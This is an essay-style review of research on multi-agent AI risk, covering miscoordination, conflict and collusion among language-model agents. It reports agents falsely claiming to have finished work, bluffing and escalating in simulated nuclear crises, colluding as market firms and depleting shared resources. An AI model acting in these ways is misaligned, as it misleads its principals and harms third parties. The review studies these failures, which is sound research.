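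Seven of the other ten case studies summarise published experiments, six with language models and one with trading agents trained by reinforcement learning. Another summarises a statistical study of petrol prices in Germany. The last two are historical. One covers the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged, and the other covers automated weapons, including a Soviet system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated.

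So only three of the thirteen are about events outside a laboratory or simulation, and none of those three involved language-model agents. This is understandable, since groups of advanced agents were still rare. But it means the case for real-world danger from such groups rests on extrapolation, either from simpler programs in real markets or from language models in artificial settings.

Hammond and colleagues label each case study with the failure modes and risk factors it illustrates. Five are labelled as conflict, two as collusion and one as miscoordination. The other five have no failure mode label: the rewritten articles, the attack on the scorer, the flash crash, a study of malicious content spreading between agents, and a study of how an attacker can combine individually safe models to do harm. More than a third of the case studies therefore fall outside the classification by goals,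 which suggests that it covers only some of the risks that worried Hammond and colleagues.

Emergent agency is the only entry without its own case study. Hammond and colleagues explain that they know of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, nor of any collective agency that poses an obvious risk. They do apply the label to two case studies from other entries, one on petrol prices and one on combining safe models. Given the lack of examples, these are best read as hints of what emergent agency might look like.

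### Where the four capabilities went

The table below shows where the main topics of the 2020 agenda appear in the 2025 report. The last four rows are risk factors that had no section in 2020.

| 2020 agenda | Place in the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| Understanding: others' behaviour, preferences and beliefs | Remedy for miscoordination and for information asymmetries |
| Communication: common ground | Remedy for miscoordination |
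| Communication: bandwidth and latency | Instance of information asymmetries |
| Communication: teaching | No entry |
| Communication: honesty under mixed motives | Deception is an instance of information asymmetries, and truthful AI is a remedy |
| Commitment | Risk factor, and also a remedy for conflict |
| Institutions: norms and conventions | Remedy for miscoordination |
| Institutions: mechanism design and bargaining | Remedies for conflict and for information asymmetries |
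| Institutions: social choice | Discussion of ethics, on agents that serve several principals |
| Institutions: reputation systems | Remedy for problems of commitment and trust |
| Downsides: collusion | Failure mode |
| Downsides: coercion | Instance of conflict and of commitment and trust |
| Downsides: competition that teaches aggression | Instance of selection pressures |
| **No counterpart** | Network effects |
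| **No counterpart** | Destabilising dynamics |
| **No counterpart** | Emergent agency |
| **No counterpart** | Multi-agent security |

Commitment is the only one of the four capabilities that still has its own heading, and the 2025 report treats it as a source of danger as well as a solution. Understanding and communication now appear as remedies, mostly for the failure that Hammond and colleagues expect to become rarer anyway.

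The report is organised by failures, and a rule or a court can help with almost any of them, so discussion of institutions is scattered across it. This doesn't show that anyone thought institutions less important, but it makes them easy to overlook, which is unfortunate if Fearon was right about how much they matter.

The four new risk factors draw more on complex systems research and computer security than on game theory. Dafoe and colleagues introduced their cooperative capabilities through two-player games, which are poorly suited to modelling network failures or swarm attacks.

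Hammond and colleagues also say that, unlike earlier agendas, they discuss undesirable cooperation. This slightly overstates the difference, because Dafoe and colleagues had a subsection called "Exclusion and Collusion". But collusion was only a caveat near the end of the 2020 paper, and it is one of the three main failures in the 2025 report.

### Are conflict and collusion failures?

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, find the three categories useful but argue that only miscoordination is a "proper failure", meaning that agents don't reach their objectives. Engineers can make it less likely with common standards and better handling of errors. They expect conflict and collusion from agents that maximise their own utility. If these behaviours increase their utility, they argue, agents will drift towards them regardless of safety training.

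As a remedy, Pierucci and colleagues propose changing the agents' incentives. A system outside the agents would monitor them and impose sanctions larger than anything they could gain by breaking the rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the 2020 agenda, defecting gains a player 0.5, so a guaranteed fine of more than 0.5 for defecting would make cooperation the better choice for both players.

A companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, offers some support. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested sanctions on pairs of language models acting as competing firms in a simulated market. With sanctions, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban brought no reliable improvement.

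The disagreement is partly about whose failure it is, since Pierucci and colleagues ask whether the agents failed and Hammond and colleagues ask whether the system did. In miscoordination, the agents fall short of their own shared goal. In conflict, each agent may do the best it can given what the others do, but they still end up worse off than they could all have been. In collusion, the agents may get exactly what they want, but their designers or the public would consider the outcome a failure.

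The claim that miscoordination needs engineering while conflict needs incentives also has a problem. Suppose two agents with identical goals both use the slower of two file formats. Neither gains by switching alone, so each is already maximising its utility given the other's choice, yet they are miscoordinating. Some conflicts, meanwhile, benefit nobody, as when two drivers in a game of Chicken both refuse to swerve, or when a deal collapses because neither side knew the other's limit. Better information might save the deal without sanctions.

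### Other ways to sort the risks

Pierucci and colleagues also describe a classification of risks by scale, which some of them helped develop in an earlier paper led by Bisconti. *Micro-level* risks arise in direct exchanges between a few agents, for example when the meaning of a shared term drifts. *Meso-level* risks arise in groups, for example when agents settle on a false consensus. *Macro-level* risks affect the whole system, and miscoordination, conflict and collusion all fall in this category.

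Classifying failures by scale may help someone decide where to put a monitor, but scale is a poor guide to the kind of problem. Collusion in the companion paper's simulated markets would count as a macro-level risk, even though each market had only two firms. The scale of a failure also doesn't indicate whether more capable agents would make it better or worse.

Other researchers have started from observed failures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a dataset by Cemri and others, with more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work in seven software frameworks. The dataset led to a list of fourteen failure modes in three groups: poor specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking or ending a task. Such a list is valuable because everything on it has happened. However, these frameworks normally put a team of agents to work for one user.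 They rarely include agents with rival principals, so we could learn little from the records about conflict or collusion, even if both were very dangerous.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 benchmarks and makes multi-agent risks one of ten categories, alongside others such as privacy and memory. Within that category it mentions collusion, coordination failures, cascading errors, information leaks and emergent harmful behaviour, but not conflict between agents that serve different people. That may suit a company testing a single product, but it would be a serious gap for anyone preparing for a market in which millions of agents bargain with one another.

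The hardest problem for the 2025 classification may be deciding who "we" are in the question "do we want these agents to cooperate?" Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Idowu and others on the "boundary problem" of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation. Suppose the agents of two rival shops exchange information. Almost everyone benefits if they share lists of stolen credit cards, but customers may pay more if they share next week's prices. The shops' payoffs are enough to work out whether their agents fell short of the Pareto frontier, but calling their cooperation collusion also requires knowing how it affected the customers and deciding whose interests should count.

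## Miscoordination: agents that share a goal and still fail

In miscoordination, all the agents want the same outcome, so there is no question of whose interests should count. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues called it the simplest kind of cooperation failure. They expected it to fade as AI systems became more capable, though it might remain a risk in the near term. Later experiments allow a fairly direct test of this expectation.

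The most likely setting is one principal with several agents working on a single job. The principal might split the job because its parts must be done in different places at once, or might want a spare agent in case one breaks down.

### How agents miss a shared goal

Hammond and colleagues describe three instances of miscoordination, beginning with *incompatible strategies*. Suppose two cars are ahead of an ambulance on a two-lane road and must pull over to the same side to let it through. The first goes left with probability *p* and the second, independently, with probability *q*. They block the road when exactly one goes left, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

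If both cars always go left, or both always go right, the chance that they block the road is 0. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, it is 1. A car that tosses a coin (*p* = ½) blocks the road half the time, whatever the other car does. So a car trained thoroughly in one convention never blocks the road when it meets a car trained in the same convention, but it does worse than a coin-tossing car when it meets one trained in the other.

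*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out whose action caused a result. For example, two warehouse robots learn from a shared score. One finds a shorter route in the same week that the other starts dropping parcels. The score falls, and the first robot learns to avoid the shorter route.

Under *limited interactions*, agents have little or no shared history to learn from, so they need to communicate or follow an outside signal, as drivers follow a traffic light. Language models make communication easier, but some decisions must be made in a split second.

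In the extreme case, called *zero-shot coordination*, agents must work well with a partner they have never encountered. Researchers test for this by developing agents independently and then pairing them without letting them communicate or retrain first.

### The ambulance experiment

Case Study 1 in the 2025 report tests the ambulance problem. The experimenters fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described simulated road scenes to both copies, and each chose an action such as "move to right lane". The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 (5%) for two copies of GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning.

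Forty runs are enough to show that the difference is real. By a standard calculation, the tuned pair's true failure rate plausibly lies between about 62% and 88%, and the untuned pair's between about 1% and 17%. The formula above can also be used to estimate roughly how the models behaved. The tuned models would clash about 77% of the time if each kept to its own convention in 87% of runs. The untuned models would clash about 5% of the time if each followed the same convention in 97% of runs. The two copies of the untuned model may well have shared a habit already, which fine-tuning replaced with two opposite ones.

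The experimenters trained the models to disagree, so their disagreement is unsurprising. The published description doesn't mention telling the models which country they were in, which a human driver abroad would use to choose the right convention. Hammond and colleagues themselves call the experiment simple and say it may not reflect real driving. It also used GPT-3.5, a model too old for anyone to choose for such a job now. The test shows that a firmly trained convention can cause otherwise competent agents to clash, but it doesn't measure how often that would happen on a road.

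In July 2024 Jakob Foerster, who led the report's section on miscoordination, posted a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes how each car tried to let the other go first, so neither moved. The cars got stuck because they shared the same habit. If two identical cars each yield independently with probability *p*, they fail when both yield or both go, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is never below one half. Copying one's partner is the perfect policy in front of an ambulance, but it doesn't help at the passage because the cars need to do different things.

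### Common ground, and partners from another laboratory

The 2020 agenda had already described most of this. Dafoe and colleagues wanted self-driving cars to understand local conventions and to guess whether a pedestrian looking at a phone had noticed them, which they treated as problems of understanding. They also asked, as a problem of communication, whether a car could communicate with "another brand of driver AI" well enough for the two to travel in close convoy. They wanted researchers to start early because a poor convention is hard to change once many systems follow it.

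The remedies in Hammond and colleagues' 2025 report are communication, norms and conventions, and modelling other agents, which are largely the topics of the 2020 agenda. The report adds that agents have to notice that something needs coordinating, which may not be obvious in an unfamiliar situation. Agents with different software tools must also connect the same words to the same actions. Systems built from the same base model, however, may reason about one another more easily.

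Research on cooperating with unfamiliar partners is older than either document. In 2010, Peter Stone and co-authors set out the problem of *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent joins teammates it did not train with. Researchers usually trained cooperative agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. The copies tend to invent a private code that is useless with anyone else. *Other-Play*, a 2020 method that the agenda cites, discourages agents from relying on arbitrary choices between interchangeable options. *Off-belief learning* (2021) makes an agent interpret its partner's moves as if they came from a fixed reference strategy, so that no private code can develop. Other researchers trained agents with a varied population of partners.

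Some of this worked very well by the field's usual measure, *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same method. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives scores for two-player Hanabi, where 25 is perfect. Agents from an ordinary self-play method scored 24.5 with copies of themselves and 15.6 with agents from another run. A variant that encourages more random exploration in training raised the cross-play score to 24.4.

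But those same agents scored only 4.4 with a bot that follows human players' conventions, and 11.6 with bots trained on records of human games. They had learned to cooperate with unfamiliar agents from their own laboratory, which isn't enough for the convoy with two brands of car or for playing with a human partner.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

The argument for leaving miscoordination to general AI progress is that agents with the same goal can coordinate by talking. One agent can announce what it will do and the others can follow, since none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. Language models can make such announcements, so by this argument teams of them should do well.

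*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) studied seven frameworks for teams of language-model agents and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. The later version of the paper covers coding, mathematics and general tasks, with models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families. Cemri and colleagues concluded that the failures needed more sophisticated solutions than the ones they had tried. However, these rates don't show that teamwork caused the failures, since a single agent might have failed at the same tasks.

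*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison using 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents each had to add one feature to the same code, working in separate copies and exchanging messages freely. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The experimenters then merged the agents' work and tested both features. Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent adding both features. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four.

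The messages reduced direct clashes in the code but made no statistically significant difference to success, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on them. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn clashed in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. In one failed task, the agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

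That is a weak point in the argument from announcements. A single word was enough for language models to coordinate in the Stag Hunt, where there were only two possible actions and everyone knew both. A programmer's plan has hundreds of details, and the agent has to work out which ones its partner needs to know.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 of the failed attempts to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but carried on as if the partner's work would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example because a question got no answer. The broken promises differ from the commitment problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma because no agent gained by breaking them. Stronger incentives therefore seem unlikely to help when an agent reports finishing work it never did.

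Other teams of researchers found much the same during 2026:

- In one run described in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), 45% of the replies from agents built on Gemini 3 Flash were wasted, many of them announcements that the agent was idle. In another run, all three agents claimed the same task at once.
- *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) covers 11 models from 7 providers. Pairs in which each agent saw part of a problem fell short of what one agent could do with all of it.
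- In *Sanzaru* (2026), a lone agent solved 90% of a set of bomb puzzles, while teams of three solved 41% of the same puzzles. Across seven models, communication accounted for about 60% of the losses.

So doing a task well and coordinating on it with other agents are different skills. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites the same finding from ALEM, a benchmark that placed teams of 13 different models in open-ended game worlds. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), which introduced ALEM, adds that among models with published weights, larger ones did not consistently coordinate better.

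These results are consistent with the trend Hammond and colleagues predicted, because a gap between one agent and a team at one moment can still shrink over time, and a model's size is only a rough guide to its general ability. *Sanzaru* offers some signs of such a trend. Weaker teams often never established a shared code, while stronger teams more often got the message through and failed at a later stage. *The Collaboration Tax* points to a different remedy, since simple changes to the instructions could address much of the loss. If adding a sentence to the prompt fixes a failure, the model probably already had the ability but wasn't using it.

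These studies also mostly concern agents that work for one user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares Cemri and colleagues' categories with failures among agents that have separate principals and private information. Some categories, such as losing a shared conversation history, disappear in that setting, and new ones appear. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also found gaps in the categories, as 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub were of types not on Cemri and colleagues' list.

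### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Hayler and colleagues looked for miscoordination in games so simple that nothing else could explain a failure. In one of their nine games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal without losing points by leaving a light off or turning it on, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall between them so that Bob sees the animal.

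Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Alice uses the light instead and Bob guesses, the expected score is 10*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 20*s* − 10, where *s* is the probability that he reads the light as she intended. This is more than 5 only if *s* is above 75%. Two strangers have no agreed meaning for the light, so *s* is about one half, the expected score is about zero, and Alice should remove the wall.

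Many leading models of the time gambled on the light instead. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, decided that "on" usually means the first option, cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, called dog the "natural convention" for "on". When models wrote programs to play the game, they often relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog in English but after it in German (*Hund*, *Katze*).

GPT-5.2 at first removed the wall in about 75% of cases. When it was told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5%. In the other cases it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games.

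More capable models weren't reliably better at this. Qwen3-14B, a small model, found the right strategy, while a far larger model from the same family did not. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues tried adding a short set of shared principles to the prompt, chiefly a warning against arbitrary conventions. The principles reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2, but they also made agents too cautious in games where they could have worked out a convention as they played.

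### The newest models

Chirra and colleagues reported a much more favourable result in a paper dated 30 November 2026. Foerster and Chirra co-wrote both papers. In this experiment, models had up to two hours to write a program that would play a cooperative game well with a partner someone else had developed. The models could test and revise their programs, but only by having each program play with copies of itself. Each run began afresh with differently worded instructions.

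One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two cooks share a kitchen. These are average scores over its six standard layouts, calculated from the paper's results:

| Method | With its own copy | With an agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Other-Play | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

The older methods' performance nearly collapses with an unfamiliar partner, while the newest models' performance drops very little. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. In Yokai, a memory card game, both models' programs beat a small sample of human pairs in the one setting with a human comparison.

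The models might have read about these games in training, although GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchen layouts, and the coding agents also did well on two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed. Models trained on much the same text may also share habits, which would help them coordinate with each other but not necessarily with anyone else. Chirra and colleagues accept that shared knowledge may help, and point out that people rely on it too.

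The chance to revise explains some, but not all, of the difference between the two papers' results. Hayler and colleagues' models wrote their programs in one go, whereas Chirra and colleagues found that repeated testing seemed essential for consistently good results. But weaker models given the same chance to revise still scored lower.

### Was the 2020 goal met?

For games in which everyone wants the same thing, the goal of building agents that can cooperate with strangers is now close. Most of the recent gain came from general capability. Gessler and co-authors, who designed Overcooked V2, had expected that further progress would need new algorithms, and instead general-purpose models overtook the specialised methods. (Their developers may have trained them to work in teams as well, in which case "general capability" already includes some cooperation training.)

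Cooperation research still supplied the games and the cross-play measure, without which nobody could have seen the improvement, and the Cooperative AI Foundation partly funded Chirra's doctoral work. In Hanabi, the older methods also still score higher when playing with agents from another run, at about 24 points to the new models' 21. The best partner for the bot with human conventions was a hybrid, in which Chirra and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra's program to guide an agent trained by self-play. This pairing scored 22.0, slightly more than the bot gets with its own copy. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 with the same bot unaided and 20.3 after reading a description of the conventions.

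Less is known about how agents coordinate in ordinary work. The models that did badly in *CooperBench* date from 2025, and their successors may do much better. Chirra and colleagues tested programs in simulated games and warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

Hammond and colleagues were probably right that more capable systems can coordinate better, but it is more doubtful that they will do so unprompted. In the successful experiments, the instructions told the models to prepare for unfamiliar partners. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for the best score with a copy of the same agent, the more capable models scored higher, but their scores fell more with an unfamiliar partner. A company that sells teams of its own agents has an obvious reason to ask for agents that work best with their own copies.

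## Conflict: agents with different goals that leave everyone worse off

Unlike agents that share a goal, agents with different goals may have a reason to mislead each other, so talking and planning well may not be enough for them to reach a good outcome.

A war and an overfished lake both count as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, because both fall short of the Pareto frontier.

Suppose two states each value a province at 100, and fighting over it costs each of them 15. The winner ends up with 85 and the loser with −15. If the loser had handed over the province without a fight, the winner would have had 100 and the loser 0, which is better for both. Now suppose five boats share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and the fish left each month double, up to that limit. If the boats empty the full lake in the first month, each gets 20 tons. If each boat takes 10 tons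 a month, each gets 120 tons in a year.

The people on the lake can be in conflict without being hostile or even knowing each other. The definition applies at any scale, so a failed negotiation over a used bicycle also counts.

### Why better agents may not help

Hammond and colleagues warn that greater capability may make conflicts worse, because each agent uses its skill for its own goal. Much selfish behaviour is rare today only because it is tedious. Hardly anyone books a table at every restaurant in town and cancels all but one at the last minute, but an AI assistant could do this in minutes. Assistants that constantly move their users' savings to the best account could also cause a bank run. Something similar has already happened on a small scale. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions crawlers that competed to download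 training data from small code-hosting websites and accidentally knocked some offline.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could also help resolve conflicts by mediating disputes, monitoring agreements and finding deals that people had missed. In a military crisis, a reliable system might weigh more information than a general can and judge its own uncertainty better. But they add that agents able to solve our conflicts might still have more complicated ones of their own, much as adults can stop children fighting and still fight each other.

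I think the disagreement depends on which ability improves, because better reasoning can lead an agent either to cooperate or to defect. An agent that foresees that overfishing will empty the lake has a selfish reason to fish less, while one that correctly analyses a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a selfish reason to defect.

### Sharing a lake

The lake comes from GovSim, a test that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same language model, privately choose their catches each month, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with grass for sheep or clean river water for factories.

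Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, running each one five times in each of three versions. A run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%), followed by Claude 3 Opus with 7 and GPT-4 Turbo with 6. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never succeeded. Hammond and colleagues are describing only GPT-4o when they write that the agents used up their resources in nearly half of all cases.

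Greed is not a good explanation for most of this, because even an entirely selfish boat does better by holding back, at least until the last few months. If the other four boats take 10 tons each, the fifth can take the remaining 60 tons and end the game, or take 10 tons a month and have 120 by the end of the year.

Retaliation can't explain the worst results either. Four of the models used up the resource in the first harvest of every run, before the agents had talked and before they could enter the cascade Hammond and colleagues describe, in which one agent takes too much and the others respond by taking more. Piatti and colleagues traced the failures largely to an inability to work out how an action would affect the group in the long term. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same made the resource last significantly longer, and letting them talk reduced overuse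 by 21%.

GovSim is therefore partly a test of foresight, and more capable models should pass it more often. Groups of these models may still be vulnerable to a selfish member. In one experiment, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before the addition of a fifth agent that was instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 34.8.

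Later models do better when the agents have equal power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents share a pool of $120 that regrows like the lake. GPT-5, o3 and three other models each sustained the pool in all five runs, while o4-mini did so in two. But this test is easier than GovSim because an agent gains little immediately by taking more. Taking a dollar earns the agent a third of a point, while leaving it earns each of the four agents a quarter of a point.

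Borah then made one agent a "king", which moved last and could take everything that was left, so the pool's survival depended on that agent's restraint. With this change, GPT-5 went from surviving every run to surviving none, while the older GPT-4o still survived all five.

Newer models also struggle when resources are scarce. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave five agents a fishery and the power to pass laws by majority vote. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round to stay in the game. When fish were plentiful, the community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75% of runs across eight recent models. In the harshest version, the sustainable catch shrank to 28 units, enough for only four agents, and the success rate was 2.5%, or one run in 40.

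Extended reasoning raised this to 11 runs in 40, but in all 11 the agents had voted out at least one member. Rehm counts these runs as successes because nobody starved. Starting with 100 units in a common treasury also produced 11 successes in 40 runs, and in 10 of those all five agents survived. The success rates are identical, but I doubt the exiled agents' principals would consider the outcomes equally good.

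### Simulated wars

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight nations over 14 days. They tested five language models, with a single model controlling all eight nations in each run. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list that ranged from peace negotiations to a nuclear strike. A separate model described the consequences. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack).

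They scored each action by its severity: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. All five models escalated significantly at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Military capacity rose in every condition. The average score always ended higher than it began, but most of these increases were not statistically significant.

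All five models escalated, but a nation can have a high escalation score without attacking anyone, because one act of posturing outweighs a peaceful action. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 in the neutral situation with no violent or nuclear actions in ten runs. Nuclear actions made up at most 0.21% of the total for any of the four models with safety training, and about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version without that training, which nobody would knowingly use to run foreign policy.

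The score also measures what nations did, not whether they could all have done better, so it is weak evidence of conflict as Hammond and colleagues define it. An arms race that leaves nobody safer would fit their definition.

More recent models still escalate conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises as leaders of opposing powers. On each turn, both sides publicly signalled an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The models bluffed without being instructed to. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure.

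Behaviour depended heavily on deadlines. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to a third. Every game ended with a winner, which may have made a mixed-motive crisis look like pure conflict, where conceding never makes sense.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose from a list of responses to written crises, without an opponent. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and most of these were threats. But when they asked a model the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, which makes it hard to call these choices a model's tendency.

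*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested escalated more when the scenario framed a territorial dispute as an opportunity for coercion. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and others in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices across 12 models. These results don't measure how often a deployed system would escalate, but they count against the hope that general AI progress would remove the problem by itself.

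### Does stronger reasoning raise or lower cooperation?

Early comparisons suggested that reasoning makes language models less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in six economic games. Groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where everyone benefits from contributions but each player keeps more by not contributing.

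*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four one-shot social dilemmas. All six defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they used reasoning.

Results vary much more in repeated games. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot games. The models' cooperation was better predicted by which company made them than by their size, generation or reasoning ability.

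There was no common trend over time either. At Google, cooperation rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's results don't show a steady decline. Affonso reports a fall from 50.3% to 1.5%, but that compares GPT-4o Mini with the even smaller GPT-5 Nano, and the later GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

The last round is more revealing because the players knew that the game had ten rounds, so nobody could punish a defection in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Gemini's pattern is what one would expect from an agent that cooperates only as long as it benefits from doing so. Claude's could reflect a preference for fairness or just a failure to apply the standard argument for defecting in the last round, and Affonso's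 experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Claude's result is also hard to reconcile with the universal defection in *CoopEval*, since a known last round has the same incentives as a one-shot game. The history may matter, because betraying a partner after nine friendly rounds is different from defecting in a single game. The instructions may matter too. Tewolde and colleagues gave their models selfish goals, and a model that defects when its user has asked for the highest score is doing what it was asked to do.

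Reasoning generally seems to make models follow incentives more closely. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models relied more on the other player's strategy. It also found preliminary evidence that they were better at telling apart dilemmas that look alike but have different incentives. If this is right, stronger reasoning will help on the lake but hurt in a one-shot game between strangers.

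Two results don't fit this pattern as well. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes tasks in which agents could help one another at no loss to themselves, yet more capable models sometimes helped less, even when explicitly told to cooperate. In their private reasoning, some treated the task as a competition. Tiny rewards for helping fixed part of the problem. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that remembering more of the past can reduce cooperation. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one previous round and 25% when it could see eighty, while Gemma-3-12B almost always cooperated in both cases.

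Arguably, better reasoning could also lead to cooperation in a one-shot game. Many agents will meet others built on the same model, which may make the same choices. Suppose an agent in the 2020 agenda's Prisoner's Dilemma thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability *q*. If it cooperates, it expects a payoff of *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*), or 1.5*q* − 0.5. If it defects, it expects 1.5(1 − *q*). Cooperating is better when *q* is above two thirds.

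Philosophers call this *evidential* reasoning, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its opponent will do. Critics reply that the agent's choice doesn't cause the opponent's, and that defecting yields a payoff 0.5 higher whatever the opponent does. Hammond and colleagues list evidential reasoning as a research direction but don't settle the dispute. The models in *CoopEval* evidently did not act on this kind of reasoning.

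### Cooperation across generations

So far the agents' characters have been fixed. In practice, developers replace models and users switch to agents that serve them better, so it matters which kinds of behaviour survive. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, using populations of 12 agents built on the same model.

Each agent began with 10 units and wrote itself a strategy. Over 12 rounds, agents met in pairs, and one could give some of its units to the other, which received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so neither could repay a gift directly. But a donor saw how its partner had recently treated others, so generosity could earn an agent a reputation that brought gifts from someone else. After the last round, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the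 game started again. This cycle continued for ten generations.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations ended up with significantly higher average scores than Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn beat GPT-4o. Claude's strategies developed increasingly elaborate ways to punish free-riders, while GPT-4o's became more distrustful. When agents could pay to punish others, Claude's scores rose further and the other two models' did not. (Hammond and colleagues' summary puts Gemini below GPT-4 on cooperation, which is not the order in which the original paper ranks their scores.)

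The populations were small, the models are now old, and results varied between runs of the same model. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) also points out that new agents wrote new strategies instead of copying old ones exactly, a limit that Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. If a model tends to make strategies more suspicious when rewriting them, cooperation will decline even if suspicious agents are no more likely to survive. A control group with random survivors would help to separate this effect from the effect of selection.

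### How selection can favour spite and deception

A great deal depends on whether selection pressures reward an agent's own result or its result compared with others. For example:

- Two agents would earn 10 each. One can spend 1 to make the other lose 3.
- If it does, they earn 9 and 7. It has a worse result than before, but it now beats its rival.

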